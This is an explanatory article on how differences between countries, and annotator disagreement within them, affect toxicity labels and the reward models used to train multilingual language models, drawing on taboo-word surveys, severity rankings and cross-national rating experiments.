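# Cultural differences and annotator disagreement in multilingual toxicity rewards

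## How a judgment of toxicity becomes a reward

A language model learns by predicting text from a large body of human writing, and it picks up insults, slurs and threats along with everything else. Developers then train it further to avoid producing them, often using a reward, which is a number that a program assigns to each answer the model writes, with higher numbers for answers people would want. These scores are based on the judgments of annotators, people who read texts and record what they think of them. Annotators in different countries and communities often judge the same words differently, yet the model serves users in all of those places.

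The best-known version of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three basic steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, on those preferences. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the language model toward the answers that score well. No person needs to read the answers in the third step. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early chat model, explains that the reward model learns patterns in the annotators' preferences and can then make the choices automatically.

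Suppose a woman posts her opinion of the referee under a football video, and a man replies, "Vete a fregar a otra parte." In Ecuador, *fregar* commonly means to pester, so the reply is a curt "go and bother someone else". In Spain, the verb means to scrub or wash up, so the same words tell her to get back to the housework. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that *fregar* can carry a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuadorean Spanish.

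### Picking the text and defining the label

Someone has to collect the reply before anyone can judge it. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages and found that 73 of them used keyword searches. A team in Madrid might well search for *fregar*, while a team in Quito would have no reason to. Local norms therefore affect which texts are collected, and their effect is hard to detect afterwards because statistics about annotators don't cover texts the annotators never received.

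The next step is to write guidelines that tell annotators what to look for. Four overlapping terms are easily confused here. *Toxicity* is the umbrella term, a property that annotators or classifiers assign to text they judge rude, insulting, hateful or otherwise harmful. *Hate speech* is narrower. The United Nations definition that Tonneau and colleagues adopt covers only attacks and pejorative or discriminatory language aimed at people because of who they are, such as their religion, ethnicity or gender. *Offensiveness* is best reserved for how offensive a particular person reports finding a text. *Harm* is what happens to people as a result, such as fear, humiliation or withdrawal from public discussion. A swear word between friends may offend a bystander without harming anyone, while a conspiracy theory in coded language can do harm without offending readers who miss the code.

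Datasets do not keep to these or any other distinctions. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives the most influential definition. Under this definition from Perspective, a free scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, a comment is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The invented reply probably qualifies in both countries. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the annotation scheme required only one of the two conditions, so a rude joke that would drive nobody away could still count as toxic.

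Other definitions would classify the reply differently. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) separates hate speech, which expresses hatred of a group or aims to humiliate its members, from merely offensive language. The reply might count as hate speech on the Spanish reading but is at most offensive on the Ecuadorean one. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection for African languages, defines neutral text as text without "any bad language", so a literal-minded annotator could label the reply neutral because every word in it is clean. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) counts hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment as toxic. The guidelines of the MuTox dataset, which *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reproduces, also include profanity and pornographic language, whether or not they target anyone. *Beyond Toxic*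 (2023) describes a dataset whose annotators had no strict definition and marked whatever they "personally found toxic", so each annotator's own norm served as the definition.

Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 41 had their own definition, 71 borrowed one and 23 reported none. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) found that the names and definitions of safety categories vary so much across 43 papers that the datasets are difficult to merge. A disagreement between two datasets is weak evidence of a disagreement between two cultures, because the annotators may have been told to label different things.

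*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) defines toxicity as a property of an event rather than of a text. In a toxic event, an audience perceives a violation of its norms and feels stress as a result. A profane message in Chinese scores low under this definition if the recipient reads no Chinese, because it causes them no stress. The invented reply would have one toxicity for a reader in Madrid and another for a reader in Quito. The definition fits that example well, but it is a proposal about what to measure, and applying it requires knowledge of the audience that a dataset of isolated comments does not contain.

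### Language, country and culture

Suppose the project now recruits "Spanish speakers" to judge the reply. That phrase leaves open the one fact that matters.

Spanish shows why a language is too coarse a unit. Tonneau and colleagues found that the people who wrote the tweets in public Spanish hate speech datasets were mostly in Chile and Spain, with Colombia, Venezuela and Peru under-represented. A country is not quite the right unit either. *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (2024) studies a variety that is spoken in both Argentina and Uruguay and has its own slang, *lunfardo*.

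Tonneau and colleagues note that Moroccan and Syrian Arabic are not mutually intelligible, so an annotator from the wrong country may not understand a comment, let alone judge it by local norms. In English, misunderstandings are harder to notice. "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom, and an annotator in either country could label it confidently. Perhaps because the problem is so easy to miss, none of the English datasets in that study reported the origin of both the texts and the annotators. By comparison, 66% of Spanish datasets and 63% of Arabic datasets reported both origins and showed at least a partial match between them. In one English dataset, 48% of the crowd workers were in Venezuela.

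Researchers often use the *locale*, a language as people use it in one country or region, such as Brazilian Portuguese, as a practical proxy for culture. This proxy has known limits, because diaspora communities mix the norms of two places, and every country contains minorities and generations that differ from one another. A group's average also doesn't determine what any one member thinks, and Xu and Jurgens (2026) apply this caution to all demographic explanations in *Beyond Consensus*, their survey of research on annotator disagreement. Papers and datasets frequently omit even the locale. Krasnodębska and colleagues had to count Brazilian and European Portuguese as one language because some papers did not specify which variant they had tested, and 78 of the 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* had no information on annotator demographics.

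Translation also settles the matter before an English-speaking annotator sees the reply, because the translator must choose either "bother" or "scrub". Some projects instead use transcreation, which replaces cultural references with local equivalents. This moves the decision but doesn't remove it.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators within a single country also disagree. In *MexHat*, a dataset of videos in Mexican Spanish, annotators' votes differed on about 466 videos, or about 34% of the total, most often between "no negative content" and "offensive" (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante, 2026). Any claim about differences between countries has to be weighed against this ordinary variation within one.

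Annotators can disagree about the invented reply even when they share the same values. One may be tired and click the wrong button. Another may be unable to tell from six words whether the man was quoting somebody, or whether the two are old friends. A third may have guidelines that don't specify whether plain rudeness counts. Their values do differ if two annotators in Madrid both see the sexist jibe, but one takes it as an insult and the other as banter.

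Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, tried to measure how common each cause of disagreement is. They started from English tweets on Covid-19, American elections and the Black Lives Matter movement, each labeled by five crowd workers. For the 2,574 tweets on which the five had disagreed, a linguist identified the main cause of the disagreement. Subjectivity, meaning the annotators' beliefs and sensitivities, accounted for 1,699 tweets, or 66%. Ambiguous wording accounted for 503, missing information for 360 and carelessness for 12.

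Those figures make it hard to dismiss disagreement as sloppy work, but they do not show that two-thirds of it comes from differing values. The original project had screened out poor annotators, which keeps the last number low, and about 40% of the tweets had more than one plausible cause of disagreement. The linguist also didn't know who the annotators were and had to infer subjectivity from signs in the tweet, such as a swear word or a divisive topic. The scheme had no category for unclear instructions, which Xu and Jurgens treat as a major source of disagreement, along with the design of the rating scale. Finer scales produce more variation than a yes-or-no question. Their survey also cites work in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so some of what looks like disagreement between two people is inconsistency in one person's answers.

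The reply can also cause a kind of disagreement that these schemes do not isolate. An annotator in Quito and one in Madrid may hold the same view of sexism and still give the reply opposite labels because they understand its words differently. Telling the annotators where the comment comes from would remove that disagreement, but not the one between the two annotators in Madrid.

### From several answers to one label

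Most datasets keep a single label for each text, the *gold label*. The most common way to choose it is by majority vote, which was used for 48 of the datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Another 27 relied on extra annotators, eight relied on meetings to settle disagreements, and nine excluded the texts on which annotators disagreed.

Suppose five annotators rate the reply from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (very toxic). Three in Ecuador answer 1, 1 and 2, and two in Spain answer 4 and 5. If a rating of 3 or more counts as toxic, the majority label is "not toxic", by three votes to two. The median, the middle value when the ratings are sorted, is 2, which is also on the "not toxic" side. If a third Spaniard who answers 4 replaces one of the Ecuadoreans who answered 1, the ratings become 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. The median rises to 4 and the majority label becomes "toxic". The label changed only because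 different people were recruited, and the gold label doesn't record that. A dataset can avoid this by storing the share of annotators who called a text toxic, as one of the datasets in *Beyond Toxic* does. The reply's value would then rise from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of flipping from "not toxic" to "toxic".

Researchers often measure overall agreement between annotators with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance. Suppose an annotator in Madrid and one in Quito each label ten comments and each call two of them toxic. They agree on one toxic comment and seven harmless ones, or 8 out of 10. But two people who each picked two comments at random would agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), mostly on the harmless ones. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68),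 or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Sandri and colleagues had a second linguist repeat part of their work and got a kappa of 0.591, which they called moderate.

A low kappa cannot tell carelessness from culture. A high one can mean that everybody in the room came from the same place.

### From preferences to a reward

Reward models usually learn from choices between answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short retort to a woman who keeps pestering him online. Answer A is "Vete a fregar a otra parte", and answer B is a longer, polite request to be left in peace. Annotators in Ecuador may prefer A because it is short and does what the user asked. Annotators in Spain may prefer B because A is sexist, or because B is more polite. The resulting *preference pair* records which answer won but not why. *Preference learning in shades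 of gray* (2026) describes how annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety and politeness together, while the model receives only one signal. The model may then rely on something superficial, such as length.

People agree only loosely on these choices. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites early agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic researchers and their crowd workers and about 73% among OpenAI's training labelers. Choosing at random between two options would give 50% agreement, so these rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.26 and 0.45.

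What the reward model learns, put in words, is to give the higher score to whichever answer its annotators would probably have preferred. Only the gap between two scores carries information. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, a single score has no probabilistic meaning by itself, so a low reward is not a measurement of toxicity. Nor does the score belong to anyone in particular. In the standard set-up that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lays out, developers average the preferences of all annotators and fit one reward to the result, a *pooled reward*. It takes in the prompt and the answer, with no separate entry for who is judging. If three annotators in five prefer A, then A scores a little above B for every user, in Madrid as much as in Quito. (The usual way to turn score gaps into probabilities is the Bradley–Terry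 formula.)

Developers also train classifiers on labels of single comments and use the classifiers' scores to choose training text for a language model or to test the finished model. They used Perspective this way for years. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used it to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Some researchers used its scores as training labels and then graded the resulting models with Perspective again, so a model that had copied its mistakes would score well. Those mistakes varied by language. One study that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026, but datasets and models built on its scores will remain.

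When the language model trains against the reward, a narrow difference of opinion among annotators can become a consistent pattern in its output. If most of the annotators came from Spain, the model may learn to avoid *fregar* altogether, even with users in Quito, for whom it is an everyday word. A model trained on judgments mostly from Ecuador may give the retort to a user in Seville. The risk is greater for languages with few annotators. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that preference data remain concentrated in a few well-resourced languages, and that the effects of training on them carry over unevenly to other languages.

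An invented comment isn't enough to establish how much this matters. That depends on how much countries differ in what they find offensive, compared with the people inside each of them, and on how much of a measured gap would disappear with better guidelines or a better translation. It also depends on whose preferences the reward reflects when developers pool judgments from many countries, and on whether a reward that varies by locale serves people better or only splits them into cruder groups. Finally, it depends on who is entitled to decide whether the model should follow a local norm that would permit abuse of a minority or forbid criticism of the powerful.

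## Surveys of what people in different countries find offensive

The most direct way to compare countries is to ask people in each one which words and topics they find offensive. Such surveys avoid two weaknesses of toxicity datasets, because they don't rely on comments collected by keyword or on labeling guidelines. However, answers from different countries are hard to put on one scale.

### Taboo words in 13 languages

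Most research on swearing has used English. Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Taboo language across the globe*, ran the same study in 18 laboratories across 17 countries and 13 languages, including Thai, Finnish, Serbian and Setswana. In the first part, 1,046 native speakers living in the countries studied listed every taboo word they could think of. They had no time limit and were encouraged not to censor themselves. A vulgar word for the vagina was among the ten most frequent answers in all 18 samples, and equivalents of "bitch" were in almost all of them.

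According to an October 2025 Guardian article quoted in Language Log's *Sacré bleu!*, English speakers in Britain and Spanish speakers in Spain listed an average of 16 taboo words each, while Germans listed 53. Jon Andoni Duñabeitia, who worked on the study, told the newspaper that German makes it easy to build new compound words, and that people elsewhere may find it harder to produce taboo words in a neutral setting. The longer lists therefore don't show that Germans have three times as many taboos.

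For the second part, each laboratory took the words that at least 3% of its participants had listed, up to a maximum of 252, and mixed in half as many ordinary words. Native speakers aged 18 to 40 then rated the words on six qualities, with 455 people for each quality. The two relevant here are how offensive the rater personally found a word and its tabooness, or how unacceptable it would be in most social situations. These ratings overlapped only partly, with an average correlation of 0.71. The English word "sex", for example, offends few people but is inappropriate in some company.

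The raters used *best–worst scaling*, which here meant choosing the most and least offensive of the six words on each screen. Those two choices rank nine of the fifteen possible pairs, since the most offensive word outranks the other five and the middle four outrank the least offensive. Every word appeared in 30 different sets of six. An algorithm then turned the choices into a score for each word, from 0 if raters always picked it as the least offensive to 1 if they always picked it as the most offensive. With this method, raters don't have to decide whether an insult deserves a 5 or a 6 out of 7, and they can't call every word extremely offensive.

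Among the 20 most taboo and the 20 most offensive words in each sample, Sulpizio and colleagues found mostly sexual words and slurs. Many of the sexual insults involved the listener's family, usually the mother. Words for women's bodies and female relatives filled the top places, while the male equivalents scored too low to reach the top 20. Slurs for disabled people were also on the lists for most languages.

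Sexual words dominated the taboo words listed in the Chinese, Thai, Serbian, Chilean and Spanish samples. Slurs were especially prominent in Australia, Britain, Canada, the United States, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy. Singapore and Slovenia fit both descriptions. Racial slurs often targeted Black and Jewish people, but many were local, aimed at Mexicans in the United States, Pakistanis in Britain and Arabs in Belgium. Blasphemy reached the top 20 only in Italy. The instructions may have contributed to this, because their examples of taboo words included slurs and insults but no blasphemies. Sulpizio and colleagues doubt the effect was large, since participants often listed kinds of words the instructions had not mentioned.

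None of these scores can show that one country is more easily offended than another, because each score only compares a word with the others on its own list. Suppose people in one country find their worst insult slightly rude, and people in another find theirs unforgivable. Both insults score 1 if raters always pick them as the most offensive on their lists. The ordinary words give each list a milder lower end, but every laboratory chose its own, so they don't make the scores comparable across countries either.

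Countries that share a language can be compared more closely, because the same words appear on both lists. Among the five English-speaking samples, offensiveness scores for shared words correlated above 0.70 for every pair of countries. Some of the remaining difference is noise, since even two random halves of one country's raters do not match perfectly. Men and women within a sample agreed about as well as two random halves did. But some words ranked differently between countries. *Maricón*, a slur for gay men, scored as more offensive in Spain than in Chile, while the vulgar insult *puto* scored as more offensive in Chile than in Spain, so a single Spanish list ranked by offensiveness would be wrong in at least one of those countries.

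### The severity of harmful content in eight countries

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked about kinds of content instead of words. They recruited 1,696 Facebook users, a little over 200 in each of eight countries, and took 66 kinds of harmful content from the rules of social media platforms. The list ran from child exploitation imagery to clickbait. Each person rated 33 kinds chosen at random, so each kind received about 100 ratings per country.

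Each kind of content came with a short scenario. For dehumanizing hate speech, it was a Facebook post calling people from a certain country insects. Participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any sum, so they could rate one thing as a hundred times worse than another, which a five-point scale does not allow. For comparison, they also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale.

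Some participants entered absurd sums, such as a fine of 10<sup>17</sup> dollars, so Jiang and colleagues capped the highest 5% of answers. They then rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000. If one person fines three posts 0, 10 and 100 dollars and another fines them 900, 910 and 1,000, both end up with scores of 0, 55,000 and 550,000. Rescaling makes it possible to combine answers from people with different currencies and different ideas of what a large sum is, but it also removes the difference between a lenient person and a harsh one. The severity scores therefore share the main limit of the taboo-word scores and cannot show that Egyptians, for example, are more easily offended than Brazilians.

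The surveys show which kinds of content people in each country consider more severe than others. The table gives the median rank Jiang and colleagues calculated for each of six topics, where 1 is the most severe of the 66 kinds of content and 66 is the least.

| Topic | Brazil | Egypt | India | Indonesia | Philippines | Turkey | United States | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups | 9 | 18.5 | 13 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 5.5 | 18 |
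| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 19 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 18 | 42 | 27 | 23 |
| Violence | 27 | 43 | 43 | 42 | 46 | 41 | 23 | 40 |
| Sexual content | 39.5 | 21.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 32 | 37.5 | 32 | 43.5 |
| Regulated goods, such as marijuana | 46.5 | 48.5 | 31 | 25 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 42 | 23 |
| Spam and platform abuse | 59.5 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 56.5 |

Americans and Brazilians ranked violence much higher in severity than participants in other countries did. Egyptians ranked sexual content about 20 places higher than the Vietnamese did, and regulated goods about 25 places lower. Rankings also differed for the kinds of content closest to toxicity. Harassment ranked as relatively severe in Turkey and relatively mild in Egypt. Participants in Indonesia and Vietnam ranked dehumanizing hate speech higher than others did, and those in Brazil and the United States ranked hate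 speech about excluding people higher.

Jiang and colleagues emphasize the disagreement between countries. For 18 of the 66 kinds of content, the highest and lowest national ranks were at least 33 places apart, which is half the list. But the rankings also had a lot in common. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines).

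Countries agreed most about the top and bottom of the severity ranking. Clickbait came last or next to last everywhere, and every country's top six included at least one harm to vulnerable groups, such as children. The rank of marijuana sales, nearer the middle, varied the most. Averaging explains part of this pattern, because a kind of content can come last overall only if nearly every country ranks it near the bottom, while one that some countries rank high and others low ends up in the middle. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. Severity rose roughly exponentially toward the top of the list, so the worst kinds of content had widely spaced scores, while the rest were closer together. A little noise in 100 ratings could therefore move one of the less severe kinds by many places.

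The exponential rise disappeared on the five-point scale. Judging by the sums of money, Americans considered child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as severe as clickbait, but on the five-point scale the averages were 4.68 and 2.48. Toxicity labels from short rating scales may understate differences in severity in the same way.

The rise was steepest in Vietnam and gentlest in India. Indian participants may have seen less difference between harms, or they may have disagreed with each other about which harms were worst, since averaging opposed answers also flattens the curve. The national averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

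Jiang and colleagues sorted the countries into five groups: Brazil with the United States, India with the Philippines, Indonesia with Vietnam, and Egypt and Turkey each on its own. They suggest that platforms could moderate by group, but the groups are not sharply separated. Rankings from the United States and the Philippines, which are in different groups, correlated at 0.84, while those from Indonesia and Vietnam, which share a group, correlated at 0.81.

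The list of harms came from platforms based mostly in the United States and was then translated into seven other languages. Jiang and colleagues warn that it may leave out harms that people experience elsewhere but Americans have no name for. They also don't attribute the differences they found to national culture, because their data don't show why people answered as they did.

### Countries on a map of values

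Researchers who want to move from countries to cultures often use the World Values Survey, which has run national surveys of people's beliefs in almost 100 countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to a small set of its questions to draw a map on which every country is a point.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places countries on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, based on how large a role religious doctrine plays in a country. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and reflects how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to their kin. The Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* also associates the traditional end with respect for authority, and the self-expression end with trust and quality of life. Sweden is at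 the far self-expression end, and Russia is close to the survival end.

Inglehart and Welzel's map groups countries into *cultural zones* based on their answers to questions about matters such as religion, authority and family, while also taking account of shared history and religion. The zones need not be geographical. The Philippines, for example, belongs to the Latin American zone, as Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) note in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, a re-analysis of eight safety datasets that groups raters by zone. The severity rankings did not follow these zones, since the Philippine ranking was closest to India's and Brazil's was closest to that of the United States. Applying the map to toxicity assumes that people with similar general values take offense at similar things.

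The two axes account for more than 70% of the differences between national averages on ten indicators, but this figure doesn't measure how much people within each country differ. Later calculations, some by Welzel himself, suggested that a single axis might be enough. Critics object that the map stigmatizes the Global South and post-Soviet countries as inferior. Countries' relative positions have changed little since the early 1980s, but populations that grow richer and better educated tend to move toward the secular and self-expression corner. The World Values Survey calls this movement an "emancipatory moral progression".

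A more basic objection is that a country is not a culture. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lay within countries. If so, two people from different countries would typically differ only about 12% more than two people from the same country (the square root of 1/0.8 is about 1.12). The studies used Geert Hofstede's older set of value questions, which began as a survey of IBM employees, so the 80% figure does not apply exactly to the World Values Survey.

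Grouping people by country still has some justification, because schools, courts and the media operate largely within national borders, so compatriots grow up under many of the same influences. But Taras and colleagues point to migration, global entertainment and the arbitrariness of many borders. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes.

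National averages can still matter to a toxicity reward despite large variation within countries. A modest difference in averages can change which label wins a majority, as it did when one Spaniard replaced one Ecuadorean among five annotators. But a dataset with only a few annotators from each country may reflect those individuals more than their countries.

### Words and topics out of context

A list of taboo words would miss the reply under the football video, because hardly anyone in Spain would think to include *fregar*. It would also flag swear words that friends use jokingly. Sulpizio and colleagues warn against treating low ratings as an excuse to use a word, partly because their participants had volunteered to read such language and probably minded it less than most people.

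Rankings of topics also don't measure whether people agree on which posts fall under each topic. People in two countries could consider harassment equally severe and still disagree about which posts amount to harassment, which is what annotators have to decide.

Some evidence on how much the setting matters comes from a study of behavior, not text. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 kinds of behavior, including cursing, would be in ten situations, from a funeral to a party. Everyone used the same six-point scale, so unlike best–worst scores, the answers can show that one society is stricter than another, provided that people everywhere use the scale in the same way. Norms were more permissive in societies where people put more weight on care and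 liberty than on loyalty, authority and purity, and the difference was larger for vulgar behavior. The participants came from convenience samples and had an average age of 27, so the figures for single societies are approximate.

Even so, the situation made far more difference than the society. It had little effect on whether people found a behavior vulgar, because the behavior itself explained 91% of the variation in those judgments, but the behavior explained only 40% of the variation in whether people found it inconsiderate. If the same holds for writing, an annotator who sees a swear word in an isolated comment can tell that it is vulgar but has much less information for judging whether it was inconsiderate.

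## Experiments in which people from many countries rate the same English text

Annotators label whole comments, so having people in many countries rate the same comments is a closer test of how countries differ than asking about single words or broad topics. The main experiments of this kind use English text, which avoids translation problems but means many raters are reading in a second language.

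### Offensiveness ratings from 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each region had more than 500 participants, but South Korea had only 43 and Qatar only 57. All participants said they read and wrote English well.

They rated 4,554 comments from Jigsaw's collections, which other annotators had already labeled for toxicity. The same team presents the ratings as a dataset in *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) and explains there how it chose the comments. Half of the comments came mostly from the middle of Jigsaw's toxicity scale, where its annotators had disagreed most. Another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% expressed moral sentiments. Disagreement is therefore probably more common in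 D3CODE than in an ordinary sample of comments.

Each person rated 35 of these comments from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive), along with five harmless ones included to catch careless raters. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the rest used their own judgment. At least three people from each region rated every comment, so each comment has at least 24 labels.

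Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (here China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) to 1.19 in the Arab countries, a gap of 0.39, or less than half a step on the scale. Latin America averaged 1.13. Individual ratings varied far more within each of these regions, with standard deviations between 1.19 and 1.48.

Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. The exceptions were sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian cultural sphere; Western Europe and North America; and Oceania and the Sinosphere. With roughly 19,000 ratings per region, a statistical test can detect small differences, so this result is better evidence that the differences exist than that they are large. The differences remained when Davani and colleagues controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status.

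Chinese participants gave unusually low ratings, averaging below 0.6, while those from Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina all averaged above 1.2. Chinese norms about language may explain this, but so may the makeup of the sample. Two-thirds of the 176 Chinese participants were between 30 and 50 years old, a larger share than in any other country. The differences between regions remained when the team excluded China, but the Sinosphere's low average depends heavily on China, which supplied about a third of the region's 540 participants. The others must have averaged about 0.9 or more, which is above Oceania's average. Participants from countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to give lower ratings, but this pattern was statistically significant only without China.

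### Differences between people and between countries

Davani and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the variation in ratings by source. In the model, a rating depends on how offensive people in general find the comment, and on whether the individual rater, people from the rater's country and people from the rater's region tend to give high or low ratings. Any variation these don't explain is the remainder. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. The comments and the remainder together accounted for the other 57%, approximately.

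Variance is a squared quantity, so these percentages make the contrast look larger than it is on the rating scale. On that scale, the typical difference between countries is about 30% as large as the typical difference between people in the same country (the square root of 3.6/39.5 is about 0.30). Even so, about 92% of the variance that depends on who is rating lies within countries, a higher share than the 80% that Taras and colleagues found for cultural values.

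Some of the individual variation reflects how people use the rating scale more than their values or sensitivity. A comment may bother two people equally, but one rates it 3 and the other rates it 1. The model can't separate these habits from real differences in how offended people are.

The country figure measures only whether people in a country give higher or lower ratings *in general*. Suppose Egyptians rate insults to religion one point higher than New Zealanders do, and insults to politicians one point lower. With equal numbers of each kind of comment, the two countries would have the same average, and the model would assign the whole disagreement to the remainder. Countries may therefore disagree about particular comments more than the 2.9% suggests.

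Davani and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. Two of these, Care (avoiding physical and emotional harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), helped explain the differences in ratings between regions. The team split each person's score into their country's average and their distance from that average. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care gave ratings about 0.14 higher. For Purity, the increase was 0.05.

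The country averages for Care and Purity had no statistically significant effect, and Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings depend mainly on individuals' own values, not on national norms. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was 0.27 per point, which is larger than the individual effect, but an estimate based on 21 countries is very uncertain. The individual effect is also modest, since Care scores run from 1 to 5 and the expected difference in ratings between two people at opposite ends is only 0.56. Most of the variation between individuals must have other causes.

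A person's region also does little to predict which comments they will find offensive. Davani and colleagues measured agreement using a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 with people from other regions. Sub-Saharan Africans agreed with each other about 36% more than they agreed with outsiders, the largest difference for any region. There was no difference in the Sinosphere.

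Some comments still divided the regions evenly. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a comment blaming feminism for transgender athletes offensive. Most raters in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere did not, so the split wasn't between the West and everyone else. Part of it may be due to chance, since a region could have as few as three raters for a comment, and this comment was among the most divisive of 4,554. But in general, comments mentioning social groups also divided the regions more than other comments did.

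Davani and colleagues also compared each region's majority votes with Jigsaw's original labels and with scores from Perspective. The scores matched the votes better than the labels did. The scores correlated most with votes from Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. This may be because many of the crowd workers who label such data live in the Global South. The team was especially concerned about the low correlation with North American votes because they assumed North American websites were the main users of Perspective's English model.

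This comparison has two weaknesses. Jigsaw's annotators labeled toxicity, while the new participants rated offensiveness. The team also deliberately picked many comments from the middle of Jigsaw's scale, and a narrow range of labels tends to weaken correlations.

### Hate speech labels from five English-speaking countries

Jigsaw's comments contain few of the slurs and political quarrels that matter outside the United States. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts designed to include some. An earlier, mostly North American collection supplied 980 of the posts, and another 150 each came from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. People in those four countries suggested the keywords used to find the local posts.

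Five annotators from each of the four countries, and five from the United States, labeled every post as hate or not hate. Each country's label for a post was the one most of its annotators chose. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Any two countries agreed on an average of 78.8% of posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Small panels often disagree even when their members come from the same place, so the disagreement between countries may be smaller than it looks. To measure how often small panels disagree when nationality is ignored, Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post and compared their majority votes. Over 100,000 repetitions, the two groups agreed on an average of about 81% of the posts.

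Sorting the annotators by country therefore raised average disagreement only slightly, from about 19% of posts for two randomly mixed groups to about 21% for two countries. The effect varied by pair. Singapore and South Africa agreed about seven percentage points less often than random groups did, while Australia and Britain agreed almost three points more often.

Culture may not be the only reason Singapore stood out. Lee and colleagues recruited annotators in Singapore through a different platform than in the other countries, and they warn that platforms attract different kinds of people. The Singaporeans also agreed with each other less than annotators in any other country did, which makes their majority labels less reliable.

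Countries agreed less often about the posts from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa (76.2%) than about the older, mostly North American posts (80.5%). One of the Australian posts contained a slur for Aboriginal people. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa labeled the post as hate, but majorities in Singapore and the United States did not. Some annotators in those two countries may not have known the word.

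Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 posts on which countries disagreed, using categories that Sandri and colleagues had developed for disagreements among individual annotators. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sandri and colleagues had attributed 66% of the disagreements in their own study to subjectivity. Misreading may therefore be a more common cause of disagreement between countries than within one, although the two studies used different texts and different people to judge the causes.

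### Chatbot conversations rated in the United States and India

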